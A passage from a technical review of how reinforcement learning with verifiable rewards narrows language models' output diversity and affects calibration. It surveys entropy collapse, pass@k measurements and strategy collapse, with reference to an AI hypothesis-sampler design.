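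A weak penalty also turns small differences in reward into large differences in probability. With β = 0.001, a value that GX-Chen and colleagues describe as common, a reward advantage of 0.1 makes one answer about 10⁴³ times more probable than another that had the same probability under the reference model. A modest bonus for brevity could therefore give a correct but longer theory almost no chance of being sampled.

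Equal rewards don't guarantee varied answers either. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, to output either 1 or 2 and gave full reward for both. Across several random seeds and strengths of an ordinary KL penalty, all but one run ended up producing a single number, usually 1, which the base model had favored. The optimum would have kept the base model's ratio of 1s to 2s, so unless the base model hardly ever produced a 2, the runs must have ended far from it.

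Sampling in small groups adds randomness to the drift. If B has a probability of 0.10, 43% of groups of eight contain no B at all. B earns no reward in those rounds, and any increase in A's probability partly reduces B's. If B's probability falls to 0.01, 92% of groups contain no B, so even though B is correct, it seldom earns the reward that could make it more likely again.

Another influence is clipping, which limits how far each batch of samples can move a token's probability. Typical settings stop raising the probability of a token in a correct response once it has risen by 20%, and stop lowering the probability of a token in a wrong response once it has fallen by 20%. A token that starts at 0.90 can't rise by 20%, so the upper limit never affects it, but a token that starts at 0.01 has to stop at 0.012. The upper limit therefore mainly holds back rare tokens that led to correct answers.

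Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*, isolated this effect by analyzing random rewards, which carry no information about correctness. When a few tokens hold most of the probability, as is typical of pretrained language models, the upper clipping limit lowers entropy and the lower limit raises it. In their experiments with random rewards, clipping still lowered entropy overall, so some of the narrowing does not depend on which answers are right. Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, raised the upper limit from 20% to 28% for a 7-billion-parameter math model, and entropy rose during training instead of collapsing.

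### Strategies shared across prompts

The three-answer example treats a prompt in isolation, but a language model uses the same weights for every prompt. Learning to favor an approach on one problem makes the model more likely to use it on others. Liu (2026), in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, models this by giving the policy a single set of probabilities over strategies, which it uses for all prompts. Each strategy *j* has a fixed chance of solving each prompt, and its average success rate is *f<sub>j</sub>*. In the idealized case of natural policy gradient, training for a time τ changes the initial weights *w*₀ to

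$$w_{\tau,j} \propto w_{0,j}\,e^{\tau f_j}$$

This is another exponential tilt, but it favors strategies that succeed on average, whether or not they suit the prompt at hand.

For example, a model might start with equal weight on two strategies. Strategy 1 always solves 80% of the prompts, strategy 2 always solves the other 20%, and neither solves any of the other's prompts. By τ = 5, training has increased strategy 1's weight to 95%. This raises the average success rate on a single attempt from 50% to 77%, but lowers it from 50% to 5% on the prompts that need strategy 2. With eight attempts per prompt, the original model solves 99.6% of all prompts on average, and the trained model solves 86%.

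Liu also proves that if each prompt had its own policy, exact gradient training would never lower the success rate on any prompt. In Liu's setting, a trained model can fall behind its base model at large *k* only because prompts share strategies.

The theorem depends on strong conditions, so it is not the universal law that the paper's title suggests. If each strategy is the only one, or nearly the only one, that can solve certain prompts, every gain in average success lowers the success rate on some prompt. For the base model to overtake the trained model at large *k*, the hardest prompts must also depend on strategies with below-average success. If one strategy is at least as good as the others on every prompt, training can shift probability to it without lowering success on any prompt. Liu's model also fixes how well each strategy works, so it leaves out the possibility that reinforcement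 learning teaches a model to carry out its strategies better.

Training a model on some questions can also change how it answers others. This matters for a hypothesis sampler because most of the questions it has to answer would not have been part of its reward training. Jin and colleagues trained on mathematics alone and found that entropy also fell on prompts from other fields, though by less. A model that learns to settle on one approach to problems with known answers can do the same on scientific questions whose answers are unknown.

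### The covariance account of falling entropy

Cui and colleagues derived a formula for how each update changes entropy. For a small step of size η at a given point in the text, natural policy gradient gives

$$\Delta H \approx -\eta\,\mathrm{Cov}_{a\sim\pi}\big(\log\pi(a),\,A(a)\big)$$

where *a* is a possible next token and *A*(*a*) its advantage. For ordinary policy gradient, π(*a*)*A*(*a*) replaces *A*(*a*). If the probable tokens tend to be the ones with high advantages, the covariance is positive and entropy falls. Rewarding improbable tokens has the opposite effect. *On the Entropy Dynamics in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) gives an exact threshold for a single token: rewarding it raises entropy if its probability is below e<sup>−*H*</sup> and lowers entropy if it is above.

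The three-answer example goes through both phases. Its starting entropy is 0.90, using natural logarithms, so the threshold is 0.41. Both correct answers have probabilities below the threshold, so rewarding either one raises entropy. Under natural policy gradient, entropy rises to about 1.01 as probability moves away from W. Then the correct answers dominate, the covariance turns positive, and entropy falls to 0.56. Liu shows that, in general, entropy rises before it falls only if the more successful strategies start with too little weight.

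In real training runs, Cui and colleagues found that the covariance stayed positive and closely tracked the decline in entropy. It was larger on easy prompts, where the model's confident answers were usually right. A few tokens had an outsized effect. At the first training step of Qwen2.5-7B, the covariance averaged 0.003 across all tokens but 5.65 among the top 0.02%. They therefore limited updates on those tokens, which kept entropy higher.

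Yu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, tested a more basic version of the formula that uses measured changes in logits instead of advantages. Excluding failed runs, it correctly predicted the direction of the entropy change between successive checkpoints in 95.5% of cases. This supports the mathematics of how logit changes alter entropy, but is weaker support for using advantages to explain the logit changes, since clipping, the optimizer and shared weights also affect them.

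A fall in entropy doesn't reveal which alternatives the model has lost. In the example under natural policy gradient, entropy drops from 0.90 to 0.56 although A and B keep their 3-to-1 ratio. All of the decline comes from the loss of W. Yu and colleagues separate these cases by splitting the entropy of complete responses into several parts:

- uncertainty about whether the response will be correct
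- variety among wrong responses
- variety among correct responses, which they divide further into different solution strategies and different ways of writing out the same strategy

They use the term "correct-solution mode collapse" only for a large loss of variety among valid strategies. They measure this variety with an effective number of strategies, which is the exponential of the entropy over strategies. Probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25 give 1.75 effective strategies, and complete collapse gives 1. This number is more relevant to a hypothesis sampler than token entropy, but it doesn't test whether the proportions are right. In every case with enough data, their trained models had lost some of this variety.

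### Collapse onto one strategy

Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, argue that RLVR eventually leaves a model with only one strategy. They count two responses as the same strategy if rewarding one also makes the other more probable, and if updates on other responses affect the two similarly. On a set of math problems, these groups largely matched recognizable solution methods.

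This coupling extends the rich-get-richer drift from single answers to whole strategies. Rewarding one correct solution by induction also makes another more likely, even if the two share few sentences. A strategy that already accounts for many samples is therefore rewarded more often, and each reward raises the probability of the other solutions that use it.

Their main theorem covers GRPO and two of its variants, assuming a very small learning rate, long responses, and accuracy that stays strictly between 0 and 1. Under these conditions, with high probability, training puts nearly all the probability for a given prompt on one strategy after an initial period. Another theorem gives a minimum number of usable strategies a model needs across a set of problems to maintain its accuracy. Training would eventually push the model below that minimum, and they suggest this explains why accuracy suddenly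 collapses in some runs after a long period of improvement.

They also prove that a fixed KL penalty can't always prevent concentration. If the reward gap between the best and second-best strategies is large enough relative to β, the optimum puts almost all the probability on the best one. This agrees with the tilted distribution, where β = 0.01 multiplies the ratio of two strategies' probabilities by about 148 if they succeed 95% and 90% of the time and training can't change those rates. If the top strategies have exactly equal rewards, the gap is zero and the theorem doesn't apply.

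The link to sudden drops in accuracy is less certain, because training can also fail in other ways. In one run by Yu and colleagues, accuracy on a math benchmark fell from 60.8% to 0.2% within 400 steps. The model had begun writing until it hit the length limit, and the share of responses with a final answer in the required format fell from 95.2% to 1.0%. Almost every sample then failed, so the algorithm had almost no differences in reward to learn from.

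## How much reinforcement learning narrows reasoning models: the measurements

Most researchers have studied how far these pressures narrow real models by comparing a model's pass@k before and after reinforcement learning. The trained model usually scores higher at small *k* but often falls behind the base model at large *k*. The size of that gap at large *k* varies a good deal between models, and small benchmarks or tight response limits can create or hide it.

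### Estimating pass@k

A direct way to measure pass@256 is to draw 256 responses to each problem and record whether any of them is correct. That gives only a noisy yes or no per problem. The standard method draws *n* responses, with *n* at least as large as *k*, counts the *c* correct ones, and computes

$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k} = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the share of all possible groups of *k* responses that contain no correct one. Each group has no correct response with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>, where *p* is the model's true success rate on the problem, so the fraction equals (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup> on average and the estimate is unbiased. Plugging the observed rate *c*/*n* into 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup> is simpler but gives results that are too low on average. For example, if one of 256 responses is correct, half of all groups of 128 contain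 it, so the estimator gives a pass@128 of 0.50, while plugging in 1/256 gives 0.39.

A benchmark score is the average over problems, which is why a model can win at *k* = 1 and lose at *k* = 256. Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, give an example with three questions:

| | Model 1, one attempt | Model 2, one attempt | Model 1, 256 attempts | Model 2, 256 attempts |
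|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Question 2 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Question 3 | 0.003 | 0.5 | 0.54 | 1.00 |
| Average | **0.60** | **0.50** | **0.85** | **1.00** |

Model 1 is better on two of the three questions, but its average is already lower at *k* = 2 (0.66 versus 0.75). At large *k*, only the questions that a model almost never solves affect the comparison.

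### Gains on the first attempt, losses after many

The dispute over narrowing began with Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. For mathematics, they compared five models with versions that other groups had trained by RLVR. The five were Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, a 7B model specialized in mathematics, and Llama-3.1-8B. The six mathematics benchmarks ranged from GSM8K, which has grade-school word problems, to AIME24, which has 30 problems from a difficult American high school competition. For most of the larger benchmarks, *k* went up to 128, and for the smallest it went up to 1,024. They also tested a 7B and a 14B model on programming and a 7B model on visual reasoning.

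The trained models led at *k* = 1, but the base models overtook them when *k* reached the tens or hundreds. The programming and visual reasoning results followed the same pattern. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science problems, the 32B base model was about nine points ahead at *k* = 128. Two stronger trained models started nearly 30 points ahead of their base models on AIME24 but still fell behind as *k* increased.

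Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 similar ones:

| Model | pass@1 (%) | pass@256 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| GRPO, 150 steps | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| GRPO, 300 steps | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| GRPO, 450 steps | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Most of the gain at *k* = 1 came before step 150. Between steps 150 and 450, the model gained only about three more points at *k* = 1 but lost more than four at *k* = 256, which was most of its loss there. The early loss was so small that whether it appeared at all depended on the algorithm. Models trained with three of the six algorithms they compared scored slightly above the base model at *k* = 256, and on MATH500, an easier benchmark, all six did. Their claim that base models consistently overtake trained ones on every benchmark is therefore stronger than their results support.

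Two adjustments didn't restore the lost coverage. Raising the trained model's temperature until its output entropy matched the base model's helped slightly, but the base model still did better. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.001 left pass@1 about the same and greatly lowered pass@128.

### Does training teach anything new?

Yue and colleagues argued that reinforcement learning had only made existing solutions more frequent. On AIME24, the base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once and the trained model solved 19, all of them among the base model's 23. In a sample of programming problems, the base model solved all but one of the 20 that the trained model solved.

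They supported this with a perplexity analysis. Perplexity measures how improbable a model finds a text, averaged over its tokens. For a response *y* of *T* tokens, it is

$$\text{PPL} = p(y \mid x)^{-1/T}$$

Researchers picked two AIME24 problems at random and sampled 16 responses to each from a 7B base model and from its trained version. They then computed the base model's perplexity on all the responses. The perplexities of the trained model's responses fell in the lower part of the range for the base model's own responses, which means the base model assigned relatively high probability to their tokens on average.

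Two problems are a small sample, and perplexity can hide a single unlikely step because it averages over every token. Suppose a 1,000-token solution depends on one idea, and the base model gives the token that introduces it a probability of one in 10,000. That token raises the solution's perplexity by less than 1% compared with a token that has a probability of 1. A solution can therefore have an ordinary perplexity even though the base model would almost never produce it.

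Kim and colleagues found evidence that reinforcement learning does more than select among the base model's responses. When they fine-tuned a 1.5B base model on its own correct responses, its accuracy on test problems rose only from 62.6% to 63.4%. When they fine-tuned it instead on correct responses from the reinforcement-trained version, accuracy rose to 74.2%, about as high as after reinforcement learning. The trained model's responses evidently contained something useful that the base model's typical correct responses lacked. Kim and colleagues conclude that the base model's distribution didn't include such responses, but the experiment doesn't rule out that they were only rare.

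### Lucky guesses, token limits and noise

A base model that makes hundreds of attempts may reach some right answers by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would produce the right answer to a given problem within 1,024 attempts about 64% of the time. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) therefore proposes a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K, which requires both the reasoning and the answer to be correct, and argues that RLVR promotes correct reasoning.

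Yue and colleagues anticipated the objection and read the solutions to the hardest problems that each model solved. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME24, the base model had one for five of six, and the trained model for four of six. These samples are small, but a program rarely passes every test by guesswork, so the programming results make it unlikely that luck explains the whole effect.

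Statistical noise is a more serious problem. The estimates at neighboring values of *k* come from the same responses, so if chance raises the base model's score at *k* = 100, it will also raise the score at *k* = 200. Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, built a test that accounts for this. It confirms a crossover only if the trained model is significantly ahead at one value of *k* and significantly behind at a larger one. Yang applied it to nine public models, including four that Yue and colleagues had used, with response limits between 3,000 and 16,000 tokens. Only one model passed, by a narrow margin, and none did after a correction for the number of tests.

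A tight limit on response length can also hide a base model's advantage, because a response that hits the limit before giving an answer counts as wrong, and base models tend to ramble. With a limit of about 8,000 tokens, Yang's evaluation cut off 31% of the responses from one 1.5B base model but only 12% of those from its trained version, DeepScaleR. On the same 1,000 problems, there was no crossover at 8,000 tokens, an apparent one within the range of noise at 16,000, and a statistically supported one at 32,000.

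Yang then collected 1,060 competition problems that did not overlap with DeepScaleR's training data and allowed about 32,000 tokens per response. DeepScaleR fell behind its base model somewhere between *k* = 11 and *k* = 61. For two 7B models, the data did not support a loss up to *k* = 128, although a benchmark this size could miss a small one. Separately, Yang trained a 1.5B model with each of four versions of GRPO and tested the resulting models on 3,000 new problems. All four fell behind the base model at around *k* = 200 and were still behind at *k* = 4,096. Narrowing therefore occurs in some models, but it is not universal and is less well established than the early curves suggested.

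### The problems that drop out

Small changes in the average can hide large changes on particular problems. Kim and colleagues drew 256 responses per question from two models, with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, before and after RLVR. On the 500 test questions, the smaller model's accuracy rose from 60.6% to 74.2%, while its pass@256 fell from 97.2% to 97.0%. The larger model's accuracy rose by about nine percentage points, and its pass@256 stayed at 95.8%.

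Kim and colleagues then grouped the smaller model's questions by how often the base model had answered them correctly. Of the 78 questions with 65 to 128 correct responses, 83% moved into the highest group after RLVR. Of the 18 questions with one to four correct responses, three fell to zero, 11 stayed in the same group and four moved up. The researchers conclude that RLVR improves accuracy on the easier questions at the expense of the hardest, but they had few of the hardest questions, and slightly more of those rose than fell.

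In Yang's larger sample, by contrast, most hard problems became easier and a small minority became almost impossible. For example, the base model solved each of two AIME problems 14 times in 128 attempts. After prolonged training, the resulting model, ProRL, solved one problem 105 times in 128 attempts and never solved the other. Yang divided each set of attempts in half and found the same pattern in both halves, so the difference was not due to sampling chance.

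The trained models could no longer solve 2% to 3% of the problems the base model had solved, and these problems accounted for the whole loss at large *k*. More than 99% of the trained models' responses to them ended normally with a final answer, but the responses to each problem converged on a single wrong answer, often the base model's most common mistake. Most of these problems remained unsolved even when Yang gave the trained models up to the first 4,096 tokens of a correct solution.

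Kim and colleagues measured the same concentration across all their questions. They grouped the 256 responses to each question by final answer, ignoring wording and method, and calculated the entropy over answers. After RLVR, entropy was noticeably lower at every level of difficulty, including on questions that the base model had never or almost never solved. Learning should lower entropy on easy questions, but on questions that the model can't solve, lower entropy means that it gives a narrower range of wrong answers without coming closer to the right one.

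This is one of the more relevant measurements for a Scientist AI, because the final answers play the role of competing hypotheses. Pass@k may reveal little of this narrowing, since answer entropy fell clearly in both models while pass@256 hardly changed.

### Errors, rewording and lost strategies

Li, Galhotra and Cardie (2026), in *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay*, measured variety in the text of the responses. They drew eight responses to each problem in six math benchmarks and calculated the share of equations that were distinct, the variety of wording, and the average difference in meaning according to an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers. They compared ordinary GRPO with their own method, adaptive replay, which stores up to three dissimilar correct solutions per training problem from the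 base model and trains on a stored solution again only when the model has become less likely to produce it.

| Model | Distinct equations | Wording | Meaning | pass@1 (%) | pass@8 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, before training | 0.513 | 0.480 | 0.080 | 20.9 | 44.2 |
| with GRPO | 0.442 | 0.388 | 0.057 | 24.8 | 45.4 |
| with adaptive replay | 0.484 | 0.449 | 0.073 | 24.9 | 46.9 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, before training | 0.482 | 0.484 | 0.076 | 36.7 | 59.9 |
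| with GRPO | 0.401 | 0.384 | 0.055 | 37.9 | 60.2 |
| with adaptive replay | 0.435 | 0.426 | 0.064 | 41.2 | 61.1 |

GRPO reduced every measure of variety by 14% to 29% and slightly raised pass@8. Adaptive replay kept more of the variety and solved more problems. High variety alone does not make a model better, because nonsense is also highly varied. One competing method raised the smaller model's share of distinct equations to 0.987 but cut its pass@1 to 5.3%.

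Li and colleagues also tested whether the trained models had forgotten correct solutions from the base model, counting a solution as forgotten if its probability had fallen at least tenfold. GRPO models had forgotten many, while adaptive replay kept the rate at or below 4%. But in a 300-token solution, a drop of less than 1% in each token's probability is enough to cross this threshold, so a model that has only shifted toward different phrasing could appear to have forgotten the method.

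Yu and colleagues address this ambiguity with their division of entropy into parts. An invented example shows why the division matters. Say a model gives two wrong answers and uses two valid strategies, words each of the four in two ways, and produces all eight responses equally often. Its entropy is 3 bits. Training could then remove half of the responses in any of these ways:

| What training removes | What remains | Entropy | Accuracy | Valid strategies |
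|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors | Both strategies, two wordings each | 2 bits | 100% | 2 |
| Rewording | Both strategies and both wrong answers, one wording each | 2 bits | 50% | 2 |
| One strategy and one wrong answer | One strategy and one wrong answer, two wordings each | 2 bits | 50% | 1 |

Entropy falls by the same amount in all three changes, but the first is successful learning, the second is harmless, and only the third removes a way of solving the problem. Yu and colleagues use the term "harmful collapse" only for a loss of valid strategies that coincides with lower coverage at large *k* or worse performance on unfamiliar kinds of problems.

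Researchers trained two Qwen2.5 models with six algorithms and grouped the valid solutions by strategy. The trained models kept between 84% and 99.9% of their original effective number of strategies. With GRPO, the 3B model kept 94% and its pass@64 on MATH500 barely changed, from 92.8% to 93.0%, so its loss of strategies would not count as harmful by the coverage criterion. With a variant called GTPO, the same model kept 84% and its pass@64 fell to 85.6%. GTPO drove token entropy almost to zero early in training, but accuracy rose from 48.6% to 61.0% when the model always chose the most probable token. Across the algorithms, models that kept more strategies tended to have higher pass@64. This correlation is based on five or six models at each size, each trained once.

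Failed responses also had higher entropy than successful ones, which is another reason not to preserve entropy indiscriminately. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) similarly recommends letting entropy fall on easy problems and preserving it on problems at the edge of the model's ability.

This definition of harm is too lenient for a hypothesis sampler, though, because the sampler's frequencies serve as weights. If a model used two valid strategies equally often and training changed the split to 90% and 10%, the effective number of strategies would fall from 2 to about 1.4. That would be a large error in the weights, but pass@64 would not detect it, because 64 draws would still include the rarer strategy 99.9% of the time.

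### Training that keeps or widens coverage

Yue and colleagues found that distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a stronger model's written solutions, raised pass@k at every *k* they tested, so not all training narrows a model. Their example was a 7B model that DeepSeek had trained on about 800,000 responses from its R1 reasoning model.

Kim and colleagues investigated why distillation can widen coverage. A 1.5B model distilled from R1 reached a pass@256 of 70.0% on AIME25, compared with 56.7% for its base model. They then distilled another model, using a different teacher and only questions that the base model had already solved at least once. This model did better than the base model at small *k*, but their pass@*k* curves met and even crossed as *k* increased. Of the 18 test questions that initially had between one and four correct responses, seven fell to zero, compared with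 three under RLVR. They conclude that distillation widens coverage only when it brings new knowledge. However, their training set had at most 30,000 responses and left out the hardest questions by design, so its size or difficulty could also explain the result. Under either explanation, narrowing can occur without reinforcement learning.

The ProRL paper argued in 2025 that prolonged training expands the range of problems a model can solve. Yang's retest found a statistically supported crossover for ProRL too, beginning between *k* = 12 and *k* = 63, so the longer training did not prevent a loss of coverage. Both findings can be true. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual problems and found that standard RLVR let the model solve some that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. As training continued, the model stopped being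 able to solve a larger number of problems, so the gains did not show in the total.

A curriculum can direct training toward problems at the edge of a model's ability. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used three rounds of the following procedure:

1. Sample 256 responses to each training problem to find out how hard it is for the current model.
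2. Fine-tune the model on a teacher's solutions to 20 problems that it solves rarely or not at all.
3. Run GRPO on a range of problems chosen to include both solvable and very hard ones.

Across five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, average pass@256 rose 9.8 points above the base models, whereas ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. A teacher supplied solutions, so the result doesn't show that reinforcement learning can widen coverage unaided, though 20 solutions per round is very little help compared with 800,000.

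The average for ordinary RLVR combines large gains and losses. Ordinary RLVR raised Qwen3-8B's mean pass@256 by about 14 points and lowered Llama-3.1-8B's by about 15. Qwen3-8B did better with ordinary RLVR than with the curriculum on two of three benchmarks.

Some of the starting scores are suspiciously low. Cai and colleagues report a pass@1 of 15.2% on MATH500 for an 8B DeepSeek reasoning model. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (Ba, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports 80.9% on the same benchmark for a DeepSeek model with only 1.5B parameters. A short response limit or a strict answer format could cause this gap. In that case, part of the improvement may come from learning to finish an answer in the required form.

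Ba and colleagues tested a more radical change, replacing the learning algorithm itself. An evolution strategy adds random noise to all of a model's weights to create a population of slightly different models, here 32. It measures the reward that each one earns, then moves the original weights in the average direction of the noise, weighted by reward. It never calculates which tokens to make more probable. They trained three models on GSM8K with each method, using equal amounts of computing, and averaged the results over six benchmarks:

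| Model | Base, pass@1 / pass@32 | GRPO, pass@1 / pass@32 | Evolution strategy, pass@1 / pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 41.0 / 80.2 | 42.9 / 79.9 | 41.5 / 80.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 44.1 / 78.6 | 47.1 / 77.0 | 45.9 / 80.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60.1 / 83.0 | 61.0 / 81.5 | 59.6 / 83.1 |

GRPO finished below the base model at both *k* = 16 and *k* = 32 in 15 of 18 comparisons. The evolution strategy showed no such loss on average. In the run where token entropy was tracked, it stayed largely stable under the evolution strategy but fell substantially under GRPO. However, the evolution strategy produced a smaller gain than GRPO at *k* = 1, and no gain there for the 7B model. Running the evolution strategy first and GRPO second gave the best average pass@32 on harder mathematics, 79.2% compared with 77.4% for the base model.

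Part of this advantage may have little to do with reasoning. One of the six benchmarks, GPQA, consists of science questions with four options, so random guessing would score 25% on one attempt and 99% within 16 attempts. The 1.5B base model scored 21.4% on one attempt and 94.4% within 32. A model can raise its pass@32 here by spreading its guesses over more options. The gains on open-ended mathematics are better evidence, but they are only one or two percentage points, and two of the mathematics benchmarks have just 30 problems each.

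### Small models, mostly from 2024 and 2025

Even the studies from 2026 rely mainly on Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and small models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Most of these models have between 0.5 and 8 billion parameters, and nearly all the tests involve mathematics or programming, where a program can check the answer. Model size may matter, but the results show no clear trend to extrapolate. Yang confirmed losses in 1.5B models but not in 7B ones, while Yue and colleagues reported losses at 32B.

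Today's leading models are far more capable than any of these, and their developers train them with much more reinforcement learning on a wider range of tasks. The claim that a trained model can't exceed its base model came from comparatively short runs in 2025, so it is weak evidence about what today's models can do. A frontier model could still have lost some of the alternatives that its base model would have proposed, even if it gained many abilities. Measuring its coverage relative to its base model requires access to the base model, which the developers of closed models generally don't release.

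### From solved problems to theories

Pass@k comes closest to measuring whether an Explainer does what the 2026 Scientist AI design requires, which is to propose an important theory at least once. In Yang's example, a model that solves a problem on 1% of its attempts has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. If training cuts the rate to 0.01%, the chance falls to 2.5%. An Explainer that became that much less likely to propose a theory would seldom propose it in 256 attempts, and pass@256 would show the drop.

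It is much less informative about the 2025 design, in which frequencies serve as weights. In the folder example, theory C, the billing program, had a posterior probability of 0.20. Suppose a sampler produces it only 5% of the time and keeps the other two theories in proportion to each other. Its chance of producing theory C within 256 draws is above 99.999%, as it would be at the correct rate. But the estimated risk falls from 13.1% to 4.3%, below the 5% threshold, so the guardrail allows the deletion.

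Mathematical benchmarks also reward a model for producing only the right answer. Theory C should get a fifth of the samples even if it turns out that nobody uses the folder, but a score that counts only correct answers would give no credit for those samples.

A model can fail a math problem either by never trying a workable approach or by trying one and making a mistake later. *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (2026) argues that earlier measures of diversity confuse these two failures. The first is more serious for a hypothesis sampler, whose main task is to propose theories. Pass@k counts both the same way, so a loss at large *k* may overstate or understate how many theories a model has stopped proposing.

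## Diversity and calibration are different properties

Even a perfect count of the theories a model still proposes would not show whether it proposes them at the right rates. In the wet lawn example, the posterior gives the sprinkler 0.75 and rain 0.25. A model that proposes each theory half the time is more diverse than the correct sampler, with 1 bit of entropy against 0.81. A model that proposes rain three times in four has the correct entropy but the two probabilities swapped.

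### Two kinds of calibration

Calibration means agreement between probabilities and frequencies, and researchers use the word for two different comparisons. *Sampling calibration* compares how often a model produces a hypothesis with how probable that hypothesis is. *Stated-confidence calibration* compares the confidence a model reports with how often its answers are right. In *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026) make much the same distinction between whether outputs match a target distribution, which they study, and whether a model accurately estimates its own uncertainty.

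A model can have either property without the other. A model that answers "the sprinkler" on every morning with this evidence, and says it is 75% sure, is calibrated because it is right on 75% of those mornings, but it never proposes rain. Another model might propose the two theories in the correct 3-to-1 ratio but claim to be 99% sure each time, when its answers are right only 62.5% of the time.

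Leaving the remaining 25% for an unnamed explanation keeps the first model's output honest, but it doesn't make up for the missing theory. Without that theory, nobody can work out what the 25% implies for the neighbor's lawn. The probability that the neighbor's lawn is wet could be anything from 0.075 to 0.325, and the correct value is 0.30.

Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, provide a real case. They trained Qwen3-8B on DDXPlus, a set of short medical cases that each have several plausible diagnoses. One version earned a reward only for a correct diagnosis, and another also earned a reward for honest confidence. They measured expected calibration error (ECE), which sorts answers into bins by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy. The honesty reward cut the ECE from 0.34 to 0.02. But when they drew three diagnoses per patient,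 distinct answers made up only 50% of each set, compared with 62% for the version without the honesty reward. The model with the better stated confidence repeated itself more. (This measures repetition, not distance from a correct set of frequencies.)

### Falling entropy and overconfidence

In November 2025, Jin and colleagues reported that models were more miscalibrated when their entropy collapsed more. They compared four GRPO runs of Qwen2.5-Math-7B that differed in the weight on an entropy term. One run rewarded low entropy (a weight of −0.001), one had no entropy term, and two rewarded high entropy (0.001 and 0.002). For each model, they computed the average log-probability per token separately for correct and incorrect responses.

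Before training, the model generally gave correct responses higher probabilities than incorrect ones. GRPO raised both probabilities and narrowed the gap between them. Both effects were largest in the run that rewarded low entropy and smallest in the run with the strongest reward for high entropy. The runs ranked in the same order by entropy collapse. Jin and colleagues report only this ordering and a chart, without a calibration error or correlation coefficient, and call the link a potential correlation.

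Part of the result is true by definition, because the average log-probability of the tokens a model samples equals its negative token entropy, apart from differences in how the averages treat long responses. The model's entropy was about 0.37 before training, and in one standard GRPO run it ended at 0.018. That drop alone raises the typical probability of a sampled token from about 0.69 to 0.98. The narrowing gap is additional evidence, because it means the model's probabilities separate right from wrong less well. But a response's token probabilities also depend on how many ways there are to word it, so this test measures neither sampling calibration nor stated-confidence calibration.

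Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, measured the overconfidence by training Qwen3-8B with GRPO and testing it on AIME24. Its average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and its overconfidence error, which is ECE restricted to the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy, rose from 0.312 to 0.362. Most of the error therefore existed before this round of training. *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports that, as GRPO improves accuracy, confidence becomes a worse guide to which answers are correct.

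Ma and colleagues explain the overconfidence by arguing that every optimal policy puts all its probability on a single response. Their proof overlooks policies that spread probability across equally rewarded correct responses.

Whether RLVR harms the calibration of stated confidence also depends on the test questions. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs, after removing some of the relevant paragraphs. On held-out questions from this modified dataset, ordinary RLVR lowered the ECE from 0.53 to 0.37. But accuracy also rose from 40% to 63%, and a model that always claims certainty and is right 63% of the time has an ECE of 0.37. On six other datasets, accuracy hardly changed and the ECE rose from 0.40 to 0.46.

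Some of the damage to calibration comes from one step in GRPO, the division by the group's standard deviation. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) trained Qwen3-4B to predict whether disrupting a gene would have a strong effect on a cell. The model stated a probability, and its reward was the log-likelihood of the experiment's outcome, which is highest on average when the stated probability is correct. The expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.29 with GRPO. It was 0.04 or less with GRPO without that division, and with two other reinforcement learning algorithms.

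A short calculation shows why the division matters. Let *p* be the true probability of the outcome and *q* the model's typical prediction. Raising *q* slightly increases the reward in proportion to 1/*q* when the outcome occurs, and decreases it in proportion to 1/(1 − *q*) when it doesn't. The average pushes balance when

$$\frac{p}{q} = \frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

which means *q* = *p*. But if the predictions in a group lie close together, the standard deviation of their rewards is also proportional to 1/*q* in the first case and 1/(1 − *q*) in the second. Dividing by it cancels those factors and leaves an upward push of *p* against a downward push of 1 − *p*. Predictions for any outcome more likely than not then climb to the maximum. In Bereket and Leskovec's simulated version of the task, GRPO's predictions did go to the highest or lowest value available.

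### Rewarding honest confidence

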